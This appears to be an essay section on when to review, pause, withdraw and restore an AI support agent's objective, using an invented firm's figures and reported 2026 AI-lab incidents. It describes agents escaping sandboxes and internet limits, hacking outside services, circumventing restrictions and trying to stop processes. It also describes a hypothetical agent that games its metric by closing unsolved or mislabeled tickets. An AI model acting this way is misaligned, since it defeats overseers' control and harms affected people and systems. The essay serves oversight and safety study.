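A firm can hold a review on a set date or when something happens, such as a rise in repeat contacts. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) argues that US agencies put much more effort into predicting a rule's effects than into measuring them afterwards. It cites a study of 13 environmental rules in which firms complied in unexpected ways in nearly 70% of cases. It suggests that agencies decide, when they adopt a rule, what they will measure, and that they schedule reviews that don't oblige them to change the rule.

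A review set for a fixed date happens even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the evidence may not be ready by then, and a serious problem may appear months earlier. A review triggered by a condition can happen sooner, but it depends on someone collecting the data. Suppose the support firm planned to review the objective after 4,000 renewals from the trial group. If the billing team stopped matching renewals to the list of trial customers, the count would never reach 4,000 and the review would never happen.

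The agent can also keep a condition from triggering by mislabeling tickets. The safest arrangement is to set a review date that certain conditions can move earlier but never later.

### Permission that lapses

An accelerated approval persists until the FDA withdraws it. The support firm could choose the opposite default, so that permission to use the new objective ends on a set date unless the director renews it. If he did nothing, the agent would go back to the old objective.

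The best argument for this is that people often put off collecting evidence when they lose nothing by waiting. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* found hundreds of delayed studies that the FDA had required for products already on sale. One was a safety study of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the agency approved in 2021. By autumn 2025, the study had enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

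A spokesperson for the US health department objected that studies can run late for legitimate reasons, and that a delay isn't evidence of a problem with the product. That is true, but a delay isn't evidence of safety either. A lapse can simply mean that the firm gave permission on the understanding that someone would check and nobody did, whether or not the objective is harmful.

A more serious objection is that automatic lapse would sometimes remove things that work. If accelerated approvals had lapsed whenever a trial ran late, patients might have lost one of the three approvals that produced most of the extra years of life.

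The support firm can estimate this cost. Given the director's 30% chance of harm, the firm would gain an average of $50,000 a month from applying the objective to everyone, or $300,000 over six months without a review. If the objective instead lapsed for one month and a review then correctly determined whether to keep it, the firm would have a 70% chance of saving $100,000 a month for the other five months and a 30% chance of using the old objective. That is worth $350,000 on average, $50,000 more than continuing without a review.

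If the lapse lasted two months, however, the average would fall to $280,000, which is worse than having no review. Even a one-month lapse loses money once the firm pays $61,000 to bring its support staff back. The rule works best if the threat of a lapse makes people produce the evidence on time, because the firm would then avoid the interruption and gain $420,000.

If the change has reached only 5% of customers, the support staff are still in place, so the firm can let permission lapse with little disruption. If it has reached 95%, the firm should give a month's warning before permission lapses and let the finance director grant one short extension.

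Stopping an objective can also prevent the collection of evidence that would have settled the question. If the 10,000 trial customers went back to the old objective in June, none of them would have spent a full year under the new one by January 2028. When the evidence is complete but inconclusive, the better default is therefore to keep the objective at its present size rather than let permission lapse. Permission should still lapse when evidence is missing.

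A lapse rule also gives an opponent of the objective an easy way to end it. A head of support who wanted her staff back could just not arrange the phone calls. The extension protects against this, and the firm should also have someone with no stake in the result collect the evidence.

Renewal can also become automatic, as approving permission requests in Claude Code can. The firm can make this less likely by requiring new results for each renewal.

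### An inconclusive result in June 2027

Suppose that by the time the director meets his staff on 7 June 2027, they have phoned 600 customers in each group. They found an unsolved problem in 16% of cases under the new objective and 12% under the old one. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 8.

Based on the firm's records, an unsolved problem seems to make a customer 20 percentage points more likely to cancel. If nearly every customer contacts support during the year, the new objective would raise cancellations by about 0.8 points, with a range from 0 to 1.6. The firm breaks even at a 1.2-point rise, so the objective could make or lose money. The range would be wider if it included uncertainty about the 20-point figure.

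The renewal data are inconclusive. About 4,165 customers in each group have reached their renewal date, and 10.6% cancelled under the new objective, compared with 10.0% under the old one. The uncertainty range for this 0.6-point difference is −0.7 to 1.9 points. The customers under the new objective had also spent an average of only two and a half months under it. If the effect builds evenly over a year, the 0.6-point difference would grow to about 2.9 points by the end of that year.

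At 0.8 points, the agent's objective would still gain the firm $0.4 million a year if it applied to everyone. But the stricter rival, which excludes tickets with repeat contacts, may be better. The firm expects it to save $0.9 million and do a fifth as much harm, for a gain of about $0.74 million. If h is the rise in cancellations under the agent's objective, in percentage points, the yearly gains in millions of dollars are

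1.2 − h for the agent's objective, and 0.9 − 0.2h for the rival

The agent's objective is better only if h is below about 0.4. The firm estimates h at about 0.8, though nobody has tested the rival yet.

The director decides to hold the agent's objective at 5% and test the rival on another 5%. Staff will make 1,800 more calls in each of the three groups by October, at a cost of $36,000. This will narrow the range for the agent's objective from 0.8 points either side of the estimate to about 0.4. On the present estimate, holding instead of expanding as planned gives up about $95,000. If the rival is as good as the firm expects, its advantage of $340,000 a year would repay both costs in about five months of full use.

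| Entry | What the director writes on 7 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Hold the agent's objective at 5%. On 21 June, start the rival with 10,000 customers chosen at random from those in neither group. |
| Estimated effect | 0.8 points more cancellations, with a range from 0 to 1.6. |
| Other results | Repeat contacts are at 10%, above the predicted 9% but below the 12% limit for a pause. The agent has closed no stolen-account reports by mistake. |
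| Missing evidence | The satisfaction survey for May, due on 18 June. A good result would not justify expansion by itself, so the decision doesn't wait for it. |
| Disagreement | The head of support would expand to 25%. One of the staff who phone customers would withdraw the objective because customers "sound as if they have given up". |
| Answer to the disagreement | Expansion would risk more customers before the firm has compared the rival. Withdrawal would lose the full-year results. The extra calls will include a question about whether customers have stopped asking for help. |
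| Support staff | All 20 stay in support until the next checkpoint. |
| Next checkpoint | 1 October 2027 |
| Condition for an earlier review | In any month's calls, unsolved problems are at least 10 points more common under either new objective than under the old one. |
| If the calls are missing | Permission for both new objectives lapses on 15 October. The finance director may grant one extension of four weeks. |
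| If the results are still inconclusive | Expand whichever new objective has the higher estimated gain to 25%. If neither has a positive estimate, withdraw both. |

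## Pausing, withdrawing and restoring an objective

The invented firm's adoption record calls for a pause if customers raise the same problem again in more than 12% of closed tickets for two weeks in a row. Suppose this happens in early September 2027, while the agent's objective still covers 5% of customers. Finding the cause may take weeks, so the firm should start with steps that are quick, easy to reverse and useful whatever the cause.

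### The order of work

The firm first stops adding customers, which only delays some savings. It then limits the agent's authority, for example by letting the agent draft replies while a person decides whether to close each ticket. Staff should copy the logs and settings at this point, because later steps may overwrite them.

Next, the firm restores the old objective. This may not be enough, because the agent may already have queued replies or set timers to close tickets. Staff have to cancel those too. Once no new harm is starting, the firm can look for everyone the withdrawn objective affected, compensate them, and keep measuring until the unseen harm has had time to appear.

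The faster the harm spreads, the less time the firm has to investigate before it restores the old objective. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for AI training under which three teams get an urgent alert when a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Harm at the support firm builds over months, so the firm can spend a week checking whether someone changed how staff count repeat contacts, as long as a person closes the tickets in the meantime.

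A written rule doesn't guarantee a quick stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

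OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that every request for output carries the job's identifier, and the system refuses the request once someone has withdrawn permission, so the job doesn't have to stop itself. OpenAI has published no independent test of the system's performance. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job, and much of September's delay seems to have come before that decision. The support firm should name the person who will stop the objective by hand if an automatic stop fails.

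### Finding the people affected

Stopping an agent doesn't reveal whom it has already harmed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. The company found out 54 days later, when it reviewed its models' past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, according to Mediafax. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

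The support firm can't identify everyone the objective harmed by searching its ticket log. Suppose the agent has closed about 21,000 tickets for the trial customers since January. If 16% of those problems remain unsolved, that is about 3,400 tickets. Under the old objective, 12% of the 21,000 would have remained unsolved, so the new one accounts for only about 840 of the unsolved tickets, and nobody can tell those 840 from the rest.

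The firm can write to every trial customer with a closed ticket and offer to reopen it, without knowing who needs the offer. This costs little even if most customers don't need it. Customers who have given up on support may ignore the message, so staff should phone those whose contracts end soonest if they don't reply. The firm should also refund everyone who lost money by following wrong billing advice during the trial, because proving that the objective caused each mistake would probably cost more than the $150 refund.

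### Tracing late harm to one objective

Before the firm blames the objective for the rise in repeat contacts, it has to consider what else changed. Suppose the supplier of the agent's model retired the old version on 16 August, so the firm had to move every customer to a newer one. The firm then raised its prices on 6 September. The trial customers have also been seeing rewritten help pages since January that no other customers can see.

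The firm needs a dated log of every change, including which customers it reached. Repeat contacts first exceeded 12% in the week of 30 August, so a price rise on 6 September can't have started the increase unless customers had already heard about it. The log should also include the date the price rise was announced. The firm can use these dates to rule out other causes, but not to show that the objective was responsible.

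For that, the firm needs the comparison group that stayed on the old objective. That group received the newer model on the same day as the trial customers.

| Share of closed tickets with a repeat contact | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Old objective | 8% | 9% |
| Agent's objective | 10% | 13% |

A manager who saw only the trial customers would see a rise from 10% to 13% and blame the newer model. But under the old objective, that model added only one point. The combined effect of the model and the objective, beyond what each adds separately, is

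(13 − 9) − (10 − 8) = 2 points

The newer model may be better at raising its score by closing unsolved tickets. Those two points could also be due to chance, since their margin of error is about two with about 2,300 closed tickets in each group since the change. The cause matters little for the decision, because the older model is no longer available and, with the newer one, repeat contacts are 4 points more common under the agent's objective, with a margin of error of about 1.8.

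The firm can't use the comparison group to separate the effect of the objective from that of the help pages, because the trial customers received both on the same day. It can separate them by removing the changes at different times. It restores the old objective for all 10,000 trial customers but keeps the new pages for a random half for another month. If repeat contacts fall equally in both halves, the pages probably weren't the cause. Each half would produce about 1,250 closed tickets, enough to detect a difference of a little over 2 points.

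The firm could instead leave half of the trial customers on the agent's objective and compare them with the other half. That would test the objective more directly, but it would give 5,000 people another month of poor service. It is usually better to remove the most suspect change for everyone and stagger the others.

Staggered removal works only for harm that stops when its cause stops. If poor service in the spring has already persuaded customers to leave, they will leave at the same rate whether the firm restores the old objective in September or October. A firm that watched only cancellations could wrongly conclude the objective had no effect. To trace the cancellations to the objective, the firm has to record which customers were in the trial and which were in the comparison group, and follow both groups long after the withdrawal.

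### How OpenAI restored its long-running model

The OpenAI model that published its NanoGPT result without permission had been in limited, monitored use inside the company. OpenAI built it to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The evaluations before its release to staff had not caught this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access.

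The company then turned the incidents into new evaluations. It says models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long jobs, and trained them to improve. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

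OpenAI tested the monitoring by returning the model to a small set of past situations in which it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. In July, several weeks later, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

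The replay is good evidence that the new safeguards can catch some failures that the old ones missed. It is much weaker evidence of how often they will miss a serious one. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays, but suppose there were 20, all of serious failures, and the safeguards caught every one. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, they could still miss up to 14% of serious failures, because safeguards with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20).

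OpenAI warns that the replays also involved randomness and that it couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly. A replay without misbehaviour may therefore mean only that the model happened to act differently. Canale and Soulis reduced this problem in their simulated shop by replaying each situation several times.

OpenAI had also designed its safeguards in response to incidents like those it replayed, so their success on those incidents may not carry over to new kinds of failure. A fairer test would hold back some incidents until the safeguards were finished. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this.

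The company's judgement of severity is also open to question. One action the safeguards missed was an unsuccessful attempt, for no good reason, to reach other employees' computers. Another would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated both by the harm they could have done. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found later in the year that some alerts had treated an agent's attempt to reach the internet as a failure because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached outside services.

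Restoring access was still reasonable, because OpenAI limited that access and kept monitoring it, as a company should when its test is weak. But OpenAI has also been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often. Each adjustment could let through something the safeguards caught in the replay, so OpenAI should repeat the replay after each one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic required before resuming training

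Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused more of its work after agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It restarted its research in stages, with staff checking each type of work separately, and some work had to wait for stronger isolation. The company held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to test the safeguards and gather more evidence about how its models behaved.

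A complete pause could have prevented OpenAI from getting the evidence it needed to end the pause. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, which let that work continue. The support firm has the same problem if it stops phoning trial customers on the day it withdraws the objective.

After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Rediff reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network controls and carry out more red-teaming, in which testers try to break through the defences. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. The training reward had already correctly penalised what the model did, but this evidently hadn't been enough to prevent it.

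Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

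OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before training resumed, teams of AI agents tried to escape from the training systems and found weaknesses in almost all of the few services that still had limited internet connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and is training its most capable models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

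OpenAI says it met both conditions. Removing internet access is a sensible precaution, because it makes safety depend less on having found every gap. But the company said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may remain. The outside evidence is also incomplete. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times.

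In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release. The company was then still holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, although no incident had prompted it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the first stage of training from November to January to improve safety and security, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Smaller internal research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders would find this condition harder to check than OpenAI's September conditions, because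 Anthropic hasn't said what progress would satisfy it.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The 14-day wait can reveal problems that appear within two weeks of use, but not the slower ones that concern the support firm.

### When a withdrawn objective may return

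A firm should bring back a withdrawn objective only when it knows what went wrong and has a test that detects the problem. The original objective must fail the test and the corrected one must pass it. If both pass, either the correction wasn't needed or the test can't detect the problem.

The support firm could build such a test from 200 tickets that the agent closed without solving the problem. Staff would use 150 while correcting the objective and keep the other 50 for the final test. They should run each ticket several times. If the agent wrongly closes a ticket 20% of the time, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing this, while five runs have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5).

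The corrected objective then starts again with a small share of customers. The firm should choose new customers, because those in the first trial may still be annoyed about how they were treated. It should keep this small stage even if the correction changes only a few words, because a few words can change what the agent does with thousands of tickets.

An agent that has learned from tickets it handled under the withdrawn objective may keep the habits it acquired. Where possible, the firm should therefore go back to a copy of the agent from before the trial, much as OpenAI planned a new training run instead of continuing with the model from the September incident.

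If permission lapsed only because nobody made the phone calls, there is no fault to find. The objective can return at its previous size once staff have made the calls, if the results are acceptable.

### When withdrawal does harm

Customers can come to rely on an arrangement the firm wants to end, as some ChatGPT users relied on GPT-4o. Under the old objective, the support agent passes more tickets to human staff, who work during the day. Suppose 300 of the trial customers mostly ask for help at night and would have to wait until morning.

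The firm's better option is to restore the old objective at once and pay someone $3,000 to answer the 300 customers at night for a month while they adjust. The alternative is to give everyone a month's notice and keep the agent's objective until then. If that objective raises cancellations by 1.6 points over a full year, the extra month would lose the firm about 13 of its 10,000 customers, so notice would be worthwhile only if a sudden change would drive away more than 13 of the 300.

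Withdrawal can also break other systems. Suppose that, for the trial, the firm set up a second agent that closes tickets after a day without activity. The firm no longer wants it, but the billing system sends out approved refunds only when that agent closes a ticket. If the firm simply switched the agent off, customers owed refunds wouldn't get their money.

To avoid this, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* that a firm first audit the agent's last 60 days of activity and map which people, systems and other agents depend on it. The firm should then plan a replacement and deactivate the agent without deleting it, so that the firm can restore it quickly if something breaks. Sixty days may be too short for a firm with a yearly cycle. An audit in September would miss a report that the agent produces only in December, so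 the support firm should review a full year of activity if it has the records.

The firm also has to cancel the agent's credentials (the keys and passwords it uses to reach other systems), since an attacker could use them after everyone has forgotten the agent. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key for outside services, so that the firm can cancel one agent's key without cutting off the others.

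Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight describes cleaning up after the agent almost as if it had never existed. That makes sense for the agent's access to other systems, but the firm should keep the agent's logs because it may still need them to find customers who received wrong billing advice.

### The support firm withdraws its objective

The operations director is on holiday when the stop condition is met, so his deputy orders the pause. When the director returns, he reviews the phone calls staff have made since the newer model arrived. Customers still had an unsolved problem in 21% of cases under the agent's objective and 13% under the old one. An unsolved problem raises a customer's chance of cancelling by 20 percentage points, so the 8-point gap implies a cancellation rate 1.6 points higher. If the firm applied the agent's objective to all customers, it would lose about $0.4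 million a year.

The 1.6 points could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.4. Even at 0.8, the agent's objective would gain only $0.4 million a year. The stricter rival objective, on trial since June, seems to add 0.2 points and would gain about $0.7 million. The rival's figure is just as uncertain, but the director has little reason to keep the agent's objective while he finds out more.

| Date | What the firm does |
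|---|---|
| 13 September 2027 | The deputy cancels any expansion planned for October and has staff decide whether to close each ticket. The systems manager copies the logs. |
| 20 September | The director restores the old objective for all 10,000 trial customers. Half of them keep the new help pages. Night cover begins. |
| By 1 October | Staff write to everyone whose ticket the agent closed. Customers ask to reopen 1,900 tickets, which takes 475 hours and costs $19,000. |
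| 8 October | A search of the log finds 60 billing questions that the agent had labelled as something else and answered without review. Twelve answers were wrong, and the refunds cost $1,800. |
| 18 October | Repeat contacts are at 9% in both halves, the same as in the comparison group. The firm keeps the new help pages and ends the night cover. |
| 1 November | The billing system now sends refunds without the second agent. The firm deactivates that agent and revokes its credentials. |
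| 20 September 2028 | The firm stops tracking the trial customers' renewals. |

Restoring the old objective in September took ten minutes, the time listed in the inventory, but the restoration wasn't exact. The firm had saved the agent's January version but could no longer run it after the supplier retired the model. Repeat contacts under the old objective are therefore at 9% instead of January's 8%.

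Tracking lasts a year because some customers renewed just before the withdrawal and won't decide again until the following September. If the estimates from the calls are right and the effect doesn't fade, the firm will lose about 64 customers, or $32,000, because of the trial. Only about 20 of them had left by the day of the withdrawal. If the trial had covered 95% of customers for the same eight and a half months, the firm would have lost about 1,200.

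The firm will probably never be able to confirm the figure of 64 from renewals, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of 55 cancellations between the trial and comparison groups by September 2028. But if the true loss were 200 customers, the firm would very likely notice, and would then know that its estimate of the harm, based on phone calls, was far too low.

The director may want to use the rival objective more widely before then. Keeping both groups on the old objective for the whole year would give up about $90,000 in savings, nearly three times the harm the firm is trying to measure. He can instead move both groups to the rival on the same day, and any lasting difference between them would still come mainly from the withdrawn objective.
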